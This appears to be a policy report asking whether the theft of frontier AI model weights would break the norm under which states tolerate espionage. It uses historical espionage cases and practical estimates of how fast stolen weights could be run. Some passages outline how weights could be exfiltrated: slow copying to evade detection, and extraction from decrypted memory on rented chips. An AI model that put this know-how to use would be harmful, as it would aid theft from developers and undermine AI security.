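# Whether stealing frontier AI model weights would end the tolerance of espionage between states

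## What are model weights, and what spying do states tolerate?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Companies that build frontier models, those among the most capable of their time, usually keep the weights secret, which makes them a target for foreign intelligence services. Weight theft means copying the weights without permission, by hacking, through an insider or by physical access to the machines that store them.

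States constantly steal one another's secrets. They arrest or expel the spies they catch and sometimes impose sanctions, but they do not treat spying as grounds for force. This settled practice is the tolerance norm. Some analysts think the theft of a leading model's weights would be too serious for the norm to cover. Sceptics think states would treat the weights like any other valuable secret.

### What a thief would get

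Most leading AI models are neural networks, in which data passes through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). During training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm, rather than a programmer, adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. When training ends, the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned.

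Besides the weights, a spy might want a developer's source code, training data or chips. Source code is the program that trains the model and later runs it, but without the weights it produces only an untrained model that can do nothing useful. Training data is the material the model learns from, and much of it is not very secret. The research organisation RAND (2024) notes that developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. Chips are physical objects, so nobody can copy them over a computer network, and a thief needs them to run any code or weights he has stolen.

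Research know-how is harder to classify. It includes training methods, ideas about a network's design and test results, and some of it is in engineers' heads. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, treats these "algorithmic insights" separately from weights and suggests that they might have significant strategic value of their own. Know-how helps someone build the next model, whereas the weights are the current model in finished form. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one so that it imitates the existing model's behaviour, without anyone taking the weights file.

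The file is so valuable because the expensive work is done before it exists. Bengio and colleagues report that the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Security Priorities* puts the research and development behind frontier weights at billions of dollars. The two estimates are compatible if the larger one includes the experiments, failed attempts and earlier models that preceded the final training run.

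Someone who wanted to reproduce the weights honestly would have to assemble the data, the methods and the compute (processing hardware and time). According to RAND, someone with a copy needs only enough compute to run the model and its architecture, the structure the network had before training began. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND's cost figures are for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They are now out of date, but they show how large the cost of training is compared with the cost of running the model. Training reportedly cost $78 million, while running the model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that such systems process. At that rate, the training bill would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of use, or roughly 11 trillion words.

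The size of model weights helps the defender. A frontier model fills terabytes of storage, so a copy in transit is easier to notice than a stolen architecture, which an engineer can memorize. But once a copy is out, the owner cannot get it back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its examples are a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak was the work of a foreign intelligence service. The makers of "open-weight" models publish their weights, so nobody needs to steal them.

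### How states treat the spies they catch

The best evidence on the tolerance norm is Taylor (2025), *Bilateral consequences of compromised intelligence operations, 1985-2020*, which grades 174 exposed operations by the damage they did to relations between the two states. After "minor" damage, the victim makes a perfunctory protest and expels a few people, mostly those involved, and relations return to normal within days or weeks. "Significant" damage takes months to repair. "Critical" damage lasts for years and can include hundreds of expulsions, closed diplomatic facilities and measurable economic harm. The top grade, "catastrophic", covers broken alliances and violence between states, up to war.

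Taylor found no catastrophic cases, 10 critical ones and 16 significant ones. The other 148 operations, or 85 percent of the total, had minor or negligible consequences. The spying states seldom admitted responsibility. In about half of the less serious cases they neither confirmed nor denied the operation, and in 41 percent they denied it. Only one accused government in the whole dataset began with an apology.

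Taylor's figures cover only operations that became public, and they leave out cases between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. He also measured damage to a relationship, and a bad relationship has less room to worsen. Of the cases between adversaries, 12.5 percent reached the two highest grades that any case received, compared with 18.9 percent of those between allies or friends. A theft of frontier weights would probably happen between adversaries, so it could cause much anger and still receive a low grade. Still, a war would have shown up on the scale, and none did. Looking back over 120 years, Taylor could name only three episodes that might count as catastrophic: Serbian intelligence's support for the assassins of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, the Anglo-American backing of the 1953 coup in Iran, and the Soviet downing of an American U-2 spy plane in 1960.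 Only the U-2 flight was an attempt to gather information, and it led to a decade of worse relations but no war.

Law does little to explain why states tolerate espionage. *Pragmatism and Principle* reports that scholars disagree over whether peacetime espionage is illegal, "not illegal" or neither. Christopher Baker (2003), in *Tolerance of International Espionage*, instead examines how spying benefits the states that tolerate it. All developed countries spy, so a government that called espionage an attack would be condemning its own agencies. Spying also warns states of threats. In 1962, reports from agents, followed by photographs from U-2 flights, revealed the Soviet missile sites in Cuba while the United States still had time to react. Spying also lets states check whether their neighbours are keeping their promises, which makes them more willing to sign agreements. Deniability also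 encourages tolerance. Bin-Oslan and Johnson summarise scholarship in which both sides feign ignorance of covert acts, even after discovering them, because pretending that relations are normal protects trade and other cooperation. According to an essay in Engelsberg Ideas, rivals can also compete through their secret services instead of their armies.

Weight theft fits some of these reasons better than others. Many states would do it if they could, and they would deny it. But Baker's argument depends on espionage revealing what a rival can do, what it intends, and whether it is cheating. A copied model reveals how capable the rival's AI is, but mostly it gives the thief the same capability, and a state that has just lost its lead has no reason to feel reassured. Baker also cites the view that spying has a better claim to legitimacy when the information serves defensive rather than aggressive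 policies.

### Where tolerance stops

States tolerate the gathering of information, but their tolerance weakens quickly when an intelligence service destroys property or hurts people. Of the 26 operations that Taylor graded critical or significant, 17 involved violence, destruction (including by cyberattack) or the interception of a foreign leader's personal communications. These include France's sinking of the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand in 1985 and Russia's attempt to murder the former spy Sergei Skripal in Britain in 2018. Taylor concedes that the grading is partly circular, since an observer is more likely to call an operation egregious after seeing a furious reaction to it. Four of the 26 were plain espionage on a scale that would alarm any victim, among them China's hacking of the US government's personnel office in 2015. The size of a theft can therefore provoke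 a stronger response, although in these cases the response stopped short of force.

In computer networks, spying is hard to distinguish from sabotage because an intruder uses the same methods to copy files as to prepare an attack. Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency (NSA), argues in Threat Beat's *Closing the Frontier AI Gap* that China's "Typhoon" campaigns, a series of intrusions into American networks, are preparations for a future conflict rather than routine espionage. The essay in Engelsberg Ideas grants that the ambiguity could be dangerous when two states are already mobilising, but finds no evidence that decades of cyberspying have caused a crisis between great powers. Weight theft looks like ordinary spying rather than sabotage, because it leaves the victim's model running as before.

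The United States objects to stealing trade secrets to help one's own companies, but most other countries have never agreed that it is wrong. Rascoff (2016), in *The Norm against Economic Espionage for the Benefit of Private Firms*, traces the American position back at least to the 1970s, when a presidential advisory board considered spying on behalf of carmakers under pressure from Japan and decided against it. Under a presidential directive of 2014, American agencies may collect foreign trade secrets only to protect national security, and never to give American businesses a competitive advantage. Michael Hayden, a former director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), thought that only four other countries behaved the same way. Stewart Baker (2025), a former general counsel of the NSA, says in *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?* that no other country does. He points out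 that France and Israel regularly face accusations of spying for their companies, and that neither China nor the G20 has renewed the pledges on commercial hacking they gave in 2015. He wants the United States to drop its taboo cautiously, beginning with industries that China has targeted.

The American rule depends on who receives the secret and why, which is hard to judge for frontier weights. They are among a private company's most valuable trade secrets, but they can also serve an army or an intelligence service. A foreign government that copied them for its own military would be doing what the rule permits American agencies to do. If it then passed the same file to an AI company in its own country, it would be doing what the rule forbids, and an outsider might never learn which had happened. Rascoff notes that Washington has reacted with more restraint to hacks of government data than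 to commercial theft, partly because officials regard hacks of government data as traditional espionage. A government that wanted to complain loudly about stolen weights could therefore use the commercial argument it already has, without claiming that AI is special.

### Why weights might be different

The claim that AI is special rests on three features of the stolen file.

Weights are said to be usable at once because they are a finished product, which a country can run if it has the chips. Stewart Baker writes that Chinese hackers have stolen the plans of the American F-35 and F-22 fighters, but a country with those plans still needs factories, materials and years of practice to build the aircraft.

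Some writers also call model weights *decisive*, meaning that one theft could shift the balance of power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that destabilising advances in AI could "rupture the balance of power" and make war between great powers more likely. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, calls advanced AI research the technology that will define the next century of global power. These are predictions about where AI is going, not measurements of what a thief would gain from a model that exists today.

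Finally, model weights are said to be *offense-enabling*, meaning that the model could help its new owner attack, for instance by finding and exploiting flaws in the victim's computer systems. Hendrycks and colleagues worry in particular about the spread of AI skilled at hacking or virology. An ordinary stolen document might reveal where a defence is weak, but it cannot carry out any part of the attack.

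Sceptics deny that these features are new or real. States have stolen weapon designs before without provoking a war. A newer objection is that stolen weights soon lose their value. The America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* estimates that open-weight models take three months on average to catch up with the frontier. If that is right, a thief gains about three months over a rival who waits to download an open-weight model. The institute does not draw the sceptics' conclusion, and warns that American AI is badly protected against theft and sabotage.

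In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a series of brief forum posts, Banerjee accepts that frontier weights are worth little at the margin if open models are only a couple of months behind, but he makes an exception for models that a company has not yet released. If such a model made a company's internal AI research five times as fast, a lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research and perhaps overtake the leader. This seems to be the strongest reply to the three-month figure, since outsiders can measure the gap only against models they have seen. It also narrows the claim considerably, because on this view only thefts of unreleased models that speed up research might matter enough to strain the norm, and most frontier weights would not qualify.

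### Three degrees of change

People who say that weight theft "would be treated differently" can mean quite different things. It helps to separate three degrees:

- **(a) Harsher responses of the ordinary kind.** The victim expels more people, brings more prosecutions or imposes heavier sanctions than it usually does for spying. Even a response that Taylor would grade as critical belongs here. The tolerance norm survives intact.
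- **(b) The theft publicly classed as a hostile act.** The victim state puts weight theft in the same category as attacks, so that a response beyond the usual answers to spying seems justified. It may or may not go on to make one.
- **(c) Force or a destructive cyberattack in reply, accepted by other states as justified.** For this kind of theft, the norm has ended.

The second half of (c) matters as much as the first. If one state bombed a data centre over stolen weights and other governments condemned the attack, that state would have broken the norm, but the condemnation would be evidence that the norm still held.

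A government can move from (a) to (b) by changing only its wording. *AI Security Priorities* lists weight theft among "hostile actions" against American AI, next to attacks on infrastructure, and urges the United States to commit itself in advance to specific responses. Its examples are economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, which states already use against spies. A government that adopted this language would describe weight theft as degree (b) but still respond to it as degree (a).

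## How did states respond to earlier thefts of powerful secrets?

It is only partly true that earlier stolen secrets were slow to use or changed little, as the argument that weights are special assumes. Spies helped the Soviet Union break the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, and in 2017 hackers used leaked American software in attacks around the world within weeks of the leak. Neither theft led to war, but governments had different reasons for holding back in each case, and some of those reasons would not apply to stolen weights.

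### The atomic spies

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for the US Congress, names four people who betrayed the wartime bomb project and ranks Klaus Fuchs far above the rest. Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked in New York in 1944 on gaseous diffusion, which separates the kind of uranium that can explode from the more common kind that cannot. He then spent almost two years at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, and sent the Soviet Union written, quantitative data on both projects. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, supplied sketches of the moulds for the bomb's explosive charges. Allan Nunn May, another British physicist, handed over uranium samples and a general report. The committee also counted Bruno Pontecorvo, a reactor specialist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, although it could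 not show that he had passed anything on before he left.

The Soviet Union was slow to use the atomic secrets it received. David Holloway, a historian at Stanford, tells the story in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). A British report concluding that a uranium bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942 but made the bomb his top priority only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. By then Fuchs had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet physicists, under pressure to work fast, based their first bomb on it.

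The Soviet Union still needed four years to build a bomb. It needed plutonium, which reactors make from uranium, and in August 1945 the government did not know where it would find enough uranium. According to official figures that Holloway cites, the programme occupied more than 600,000 people in 1951, about half of them prospecting or mining. Problems with the first plutonium reactor shut it down for a year. The first test, in August 1949, came about two years later than Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, had originally promised. Kurchatov reckoned that 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Soviet physicists had found in Germany, saved a year on the first experimental reactor. By some estimates, all the spies together saved about the same amount of time.

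The Joint Committee thought that the spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. Georgy Flerov, a physicist who had worked on the Soviet bomb, told an interviewer that they had saved one or two years at most (Salon, *The spy who changed everything*, 2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's history of the programme, gives 1951 or 1952 as the likely date of a Soviet bomb without espionage, which implies a saving of two or three years. The historian Alex Wellerstein is more sceptical of all such figures. He points out in *Why spy?* (2015) that Soviet scientists did not entirely trust the stolen information and redid the work themselves, so nobody can easily say how much time it saved. Still, one to two years seems a fair guess, because American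 politicians had reason to exaggerate the damage and a Soviet physicist had reason to play it down, yet their figures overlap.

Of the four cases here, this theft came closest to being decisive. If the Soviet bomb had come a year or more later, the United States would still have had its nuclear monopoly when the Korean War began in June 1950. *History Today*'s reviewer considers such a delay trivial in a rivalry that lasted four decades. But in April 1950 *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of American strategy, concluded that the Soviet bomb had greatly intensified the threat to the United States and called for a large military build-up.

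Britain and the United States punished the spies. A British court sentenced Fuchs to 14 years in prison, according to Time's *Spies*, and May received ten. An American court gave 30 years to Harry Gold, the courier who had carried papers for Fuchs and Greenglass. In 1953 the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who had helped recruit Greenglass. They were the only spies in the group to be executed. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist who had also spied at Los Alamos, never faced charges, although by the 1950s the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had a good idea of what he had done, according to Wellerstein.

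Neither country attacked the Soviet Union, but some Americans wanted to. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war to secure peace. *What are we waiting for*, a history of the controversy, describes how Matthews appealed to the American Revolution and to Korea; he did not base his case on the spies. Time's *Background For War* set out the strategic argument that year: American superiority in atomic weapons would never again be so great, so waiting could only help the Soviet Union. That reasoning would have been the same if Soviet scientists had invented everything themselves. Gentile's article on American military planning describes how ideas of preventive war were already influencing plans soon after 1945, when no other country had atomic weapons.

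President Harry Truman rejected preventive war within a week of Matthews's speech, calling it the weapon of dictators, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *No War Unless Russia Wills* (1950). His administration also suspended the head of the Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, who had recommended destroying the Soviet atomic stockpile, The Charlotte News reported. The talk of preventive war was therefore a response to the bomb and to Korea, and the government rejected it. The theft had a clearer effect on the arms race. In January 1950, Fuchs signed his confession four days before Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. It is unclear whether the confession affected that decision, but the Fuchs case definitely influenced a second directive from Truman, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

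Western governments had some warning of the theft before the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, so late discovery doesn't fully explain why they did no more than prosecute the spies. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in 1945 with papers that exposed May. The British arrested May in early 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, although Carnegie Quarterly puts its stockpile that year at just nine. The governments therefore knew that Soviet agents had penetrated the project, but not how deeply. American codebreakers linked Fuchs to Soviet cables only in the month of the Soviet test. The governments were also dealing with a country that had been their ally during most of the spying.

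### The Farewell affair

In the 1970s the Soviet Union stole Western technology on a much larger scale, though nothing it took was as important as the bomb. *The Farewell Dossier* is the main account, written by Gus Weiss, a US National Security Council staff official who helped plan the American response. Weiss writes that in 1970 the Soviet leadership created a new unit of the KGB, its main intelligence service, to collect science and technology. The unit's officers abroad, known as Line X, took advantage of the friendlier relations of the time. In one Soviet agricultural delegation of 100 people, about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to a Boeing plant put glue on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

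Western governments discovered how much Line X had taken when Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence called Farewell, began passing documents to France in 1981. He supplied about 4,000, which showed that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its targets and had taken a great deal of radar, computer, machine-tool and semiconductor technology. An American government report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East*, concluded that the West was subsidising the Soviet military build-up.

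Soviet research and weapons programmes used the stolen material, but it did not close the gap with the West in electronics. According to Weiss, Soviet computers and microelectronics were more than a decade behind Western ones in the early 1970s. Roald Sagdeev, science adviser to the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, later put the lag at 15 years. Weiss blames poor management and quality control, which kept Soviet factories from turning laboratory results into reliable products. He was hardly neutral, having spent years arguing that the Soviet economy was weak, but Sagdeev had no such reason to criticise it.

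Soviet engineers had done better when they had a complete machine to copy. After the Second World War they reproduced the American B-29 bomber and a Rolls-Royce jet engine, and the copied engine powered the MiG-15 fighter. Model weights are more like those machines than like technical papers, except that the thief does not have to manufacture the copies.

Most of the Western response was conventional. After American officials briefed their allies, NATO countries expelled or otherwise put out of action about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and Weiss says Line X collapsed in Europe. The CIA set up a centre to track the loss of technology, and in January 1983 President Ronald Reagan signed a directive that stressed tighter controls on technology.

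The United States also seems to have retaliated in secret. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to the CIA's director, William Casey, that the agency supply Line X with goods that would look genuine on arrival and fail later. He reports that doctored computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, that flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Weiss was well placed to know, but the plan was his own idea, so his claim that it was a great success deserves some caution.

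*The Farewell Dossier* (2004), an article that circulated on a blog under the same title as Weiss's, describes CIA computer sabotage that caused a huge explosion in Siberia. This is the best-known part of the story and the most doubtful. The explosion is disputed, and Weiss, writing in 1996, mentioned the turbines but no explosion, which would be an odd thing to leave out of a list of his operation's successes.

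Even without the explosion, sabotaging factories and military equipment goes beyond the usual responses to spying. But the United States did not announce the sabotage, and Weiss says that the KGB never detected it. Other governments therefore had no chance to accept or condemn it, and the public rule about espionage did not change. Secret sabotage might appeal to a government that lost a model's weights, because it could hurt the thief without declaring the theft an attack.

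### The NSA's hacking tools

Stolen hacking software is a closer parallel to model weights, since whoever obtains it can run it without building a factory. The NSA lost control of such software at least once in the 2010s, and probably twice.

The earlier loss became public only in 2019, when the security company Symantec published *Buckeye*, a report on a hacking group of that name. According to the report, the group used a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA tool that opens a hidden way into a computer, against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium, and its later targets were in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* reports that other researchers have linked Buckeye to China's Ministry of State Security. The group apparently did not use the tools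 on targets in the United States, according to CBS News.

Nobody outside Buckeye knows how it got the tools. Symantec's evidence best fits the explanation that Buckeye recorded the network traffic of an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from that traffic. If so, Buckeye stole nothing from the NSA's computers, and the episode resembles distillation more than weight theft. Symantec thought it less likely that Buckeye had found a poorly secured NSA server or had help from an insider.

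The second loss was public from the start. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing samples of NSA software and offered the rest to the highest bidder. The group published a large collection for anyone to download on 14 April 2017, according to a memo from CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the European Union's institutions. The collection included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. By May, other hackers had built EternalBlue into WannaCry, a program that spread between computers and locked their files for ransom. In June, NotPetya, which also used leaked NSA tools, disabled the shipping company Maersk and brought ports to a standstill. Each attack caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

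These tools were about as easy to use as a stolen secret can be, and they helped their holders attack. But they did not shift the balance of power, partly because they lost value quickly. EternalBlue worked only on computers that still had the flaw it exploited, and Microsoft had released a fix in March 2017, before the leak. The attackers succeeded because many owners had not installed the fix.

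Governments punished the attacks carried out with stolen tools, but not the thefts themselves. The United States publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, and later brought charges and imposed sanctions over both. It has not publicly said who the Shadow Brokers were. American prosecutors indicted three alleged members of Buckeye in November 2017, 18 months before Symantec revealed that the group had used NSA tools, but Symantec does not connect the charges with the tools. Washington may have lacked evidence about the thefts. Protesting would also have been awkward, because it would have meant admitting that the United States had made the tools and kept the flaws in Windows secret.

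Talk of war came only after there was damage. In 2017 Olga Oliker, a specialist on relations between the United States and Russia, told the US Senate that NotPetya, if Russia was responsible, could be seen as warfare. Carrier Management (2020), an insurance news site, quotes her as saying that its effects approximated those of armed force. She would presumably have said the same if none of the code had been stolen. A government might treat stolen weights similarly, responding to the theft as spying and keeping its harsher measures for an attack that used the model. The victims of that attack might well be in another country, as many of NotPetya's were.

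### SolarWinds

In December 2020 American officials learned that hackers had been inside federal networks since March. The hackers had inserted malicious code into an update to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds, and customers had installed it. The hackers monitored email and other data at several agencies. The departments affected included the Treasury, State and Homeland Security, and The Hill's *Lawmakers ask whether massive hack amounted to act of war* also lists the agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile. The hackers could use the stolen information as soon as they read it, but there is no public sign that it gave Russia a lasting advantage.

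Some politicians talked as though Russia had attacked. Dick Durbin, then the second-ranking Senate Democrat, called the intrusion "virtually a declaration of war", and Senator Mitt Romney compared it to Russian bombers flying undetected over the whole country. The next day Durbin said he was not calling for "all-out war", as Navy Times' *No. 2 Senate Democrat* (2020) reports. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who co-chaired a commission on cyber policy, thought Russia should suffer some pain in response but said what he had seen so far was espionage, not an attack.

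Most of the experts quoted in Carrier Management agreed with Gallagher. Duncan Hollis, a law professor at Temple University, said that warfare implies violence, death and destruction, and the hackers seemed only to have taken information. John Bellinger, a former State Department lawyer, was more cautious, because nobody yet knew whether the intruders had disrupted anything. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war says the United States may not use force against a cyber operation that is not itself an act of force, but may respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as protests and embargoes.

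The United States responded officially on 15 April 2021, under a new president, Joe Biden. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021), it formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, expelled ten people from the Russian mission in Washington and imposed sanctions on six Russian technology companies that supported the intelligence services' hacking. It also barred American banks from buying new Russian government bonds from the main state issuers. The law firm Mayer Brown (2021) called the package a modest expansion of existing sanctions.

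Even that overstates the penalty for the hack, because the same package also punished Russia for interfering in the 2020 presidential election and for occupying Crimea. Of the people and organisations on the sanctions list, 32 were there because of the election. Ashdown (2021) noted in *UK and US confirm Russian responsibility for SolarWinds attack* that news reports presented the measures as a response to SolarWinds, whereas official comments described a wider range of Russian behaviour. Nobody can say exactly how much of the package Russia would have faced for the spying alone.

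The White House also chose its complaint carefully. It said that the hackers could have spied on or disrupted more than 16,000 computer systems, and that private companies had to pay for the repairs. It did not dwell on the secrets Russia had obtained, perhaps because American agencies try to obtain the same kind of secrets from Russia. A thief who copied one model from one company would not expose thousands of systems, so the victim's government would have less to complain about on those grounds and would have to argue that the model itself was too important to lose.

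### How far the comparison with weights holds

People describe frontier weights as immediately usable, decisive and useful in an attack. None of the secrets stolen in these earlier cases had all three features. The atomic secrets helped to shift the balance of power but took years to use. The NSA's tools were ready to use and good for attacking, but a software update could defeat them. These cases therefore cannot settle how a government would react to the theft of something with all three features. They do make decisiveness and immediate usability look less dangerous on their own, since neither the loss of the atomic monopoly nor the theft of the NSA's tools provoked a war.

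The theft of atomic secrets is the usual comparison, but it is a poor match for the theft of model weights. Fuchs passed on a design. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium, and Wellerstein considers producing such material to be most of the work of making a bomb. Someone who stole weights would need only suitable chips to run them. Stealing finished bombs would be a closer equivalent, and that could plausibly have provoked a harsher reaction.

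A thief could also trust stolen weights sooner. Beria suspected that his spies' reports were a trap, and Kurchatov's physicists had to repeat work that the Americans had already done. Someone who stole a model could run it without rebuilding it and compare its performance with the original's within hours. The model could still contain a hidden fault, since Line X's doctored goods show that a product can pass inspection and be faulty. The owner could not disable the stolen model with a software update, as Microsoft could with EternalBlue. If the model were good at finding flaws in software, it could still be used to find others after one was fixed.

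The biggest difference may be how soon the victim discovers the theft. Fuchs spied for about nine years before he confessed, Line X operated for a decade before Vetrov exposed it, and the SolarWinds hackers went undetected for nine months. By the time the victims understood what they had lost, the thieves had already used it, and force could not have taken the knowledge back. An AI company might notice a file of several terabytes leaving its network and alert its government within days. If the thief had made only one or two copies, and the government knew where they were, it could still hope to destroy them before anyone used the model. Western governments came closest to that position in 1946, when they had one spy in custody and the Soviet bomb was still three years away, but they did not know about Fuchs and had no single file to destroy.

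## How quickly could a thief put stolen weights to use?

A state that stole a frontier model's weights and the code that runs them could probably have one copy working within days. Running thousands of copies would require tens of thousands of chips, and some uses of the model would still take months.

Nobody has measured how quickly a thief could put stolen weights to use, and as of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft. The nearest substitute is the public release of Kimi K3, a model slightly behind the American frontier. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published its weights on 27 July 2026, and outsiders had to get the model running on their own machines. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers it learned.

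### From a copied file to a working model

The thief first needs a complete copy that he can read. A model can lose a few layers and still work fairly well, but a copy with large parts missing is useless. At one gigabit per second, a 2-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to copy. A thief who copied at a hundredth of that speed to avoid notice would need almost three weeks.

Encryption can be a bigger obstacle than size, because a thief who copies an encrypted file also needs the key. But chips calculate with decrypted weights, so the machines that serve customers hold the weights in usable form. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of the weights in chip memory, points out that companies often run models on rented chips and in shared data centres, and that the weights stay the same across millions of requests. A thief could therefore copy them piece by piece,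 and the pieces would still fit together.

The thief also needs software that loads the weights, does the right calculations in the right order, and converts text into tokens and back. Writing it can take a lot of work. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), Kimi K3's design departs from the standard one in several ways. To support it, the developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running models, had to write new low-level code and redesign how their program reuses earlier text. They also had to write a program to prepare each prompt, since the model requires special markers in exact places.

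All of this was ready on the day Moonshot released the weights, but the engineers had a head start and help from the company, which a thief would not get. Moonshot had announced the model on its Kimi website 11 days earlier and said it was already working closely with the people who would run it.

A thief who took only the weights might get them working after a short delay, or might never manage it. RAND thought that the thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant guesses that this would take between many person-months and millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas went into the model. The participant recalls that people struggled to get Gemma, Google's open-weight model, to work properly even with a paper describing it and a faulty program to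 start from. The two views are compatible, because the names and sizes of the tables of numbers that make up the weights reveal most of a conventional design but don't show what an unfamiliar design does with the tables. An unreleased model, which may be the most valuable kind to steal, is also the most likely to have an unfamiliar design.

The thief would probably take the code too. The same LessWrong participant thinks so, and Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, expects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the company's research secrets as well. AI can also write some of the missing software. According to Kimi, an early version of K3 did most of Moonshot's kernel optimisation, the tuning of low-level code that runs on the chips. Once a thief can give much of the programming to a model he already has, an estimate in person-months is less useful for predicting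 the delay.

A Chinese thief might have to move the model from American chips to Huawei's, which need different low-level code. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. But Huawei announced support for Moonshot's K3 on its Ascend chips the day K3 was released (Zhang, 2026). Huawei presumably had Moonshot's cooperation, and a thief would not have the developer's help. Even so, if K3 is any guide, the move would delay a thief by weeks or months, not years.

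The thief then has to fit the model in memory. American companies do not publish the sizes of their frontier models, but suppose, for illustration, that one has 2 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The file is then 2,000 gigabytes, and all of it should sit in the chips' own fast memory, because reading from a disk would be far too slow. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips holds 640 gigabytes, so one copy of the model needs at least four servers, or 32 chips. Four servers would leave 560 gigabytes for the model's working record of the text it is processing.

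Compression and newer chips reduce the number of chips needed. K3 has more parameters than the model in the example but stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte, each, which suggests a file of about 1.4 terabytes. TechNews (2026) gives the actual download as 1.56 terabytes. vLLM reports that K3 barely fits on a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the older B200 chips. The model uses only 104 billion of its parameters, less than 4 percent, for each token, but the set it uses changes from token to token, so all of them have to be kept in memory. On 16 recent Nvidia chips, K3 generates 118 tokens a second for a single user, or roughly 90 words. Adding a small model that drafts the text ahead of it raises the speed to 370 tokens a second.

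Zhang considers K3 far too expensive for ordinary users to run, but a state could easily afford it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, judge that small and middle powers could run advanced models on their own territory but could not keep up with the leaders in training them. A thief therefore would not need to be a great power to use stolen weights.

A model becomes much more useful as an agent, which can run programs, read files and try again after a mistake. The model writes the instructions, and a separate program, the harness, carries them out. A thief could use somebody else's harness. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page reports that the model scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a programming test, with a harness made by its developer, Moonshot, and 67.3 with an open one. On Moonshot's in-house programming test, K3 did slightly better with a harness made by its American rival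 Anthropic (73.7) than with Moonshot's (72.9). A purpose-built harness might matter more for other kinds of work, but for programming, setting up a harness would take a thief almost no time.

### From one copy to thousands

With one copy, an intelligence service could question the model and give it a few long tasks. The number of copies it could run grows in proportion to its chips. In the example, 100 copies need 3,200 chips and 1,000 need 32,000. A copy can work on several tasks at once, although each then takes longer. If every copy handled 20 tasks at once, a figure chosen only for illustration, 1,000 copies would do the work of 20,000 agents.

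A national research effort would need chips on that scale, plus more for experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training trial models, which takes hardware the agents also need.

A Chinese thief would be at a disadvantage in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China had 15 percent. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that puts the US share of high-end compute at 74 percent. These figures are based on where the computers are located, and Chinese companies can rent computers abroad. But a government would probably hesitate to put a stolen model on a foreign company's computers, because someone there might notice it.

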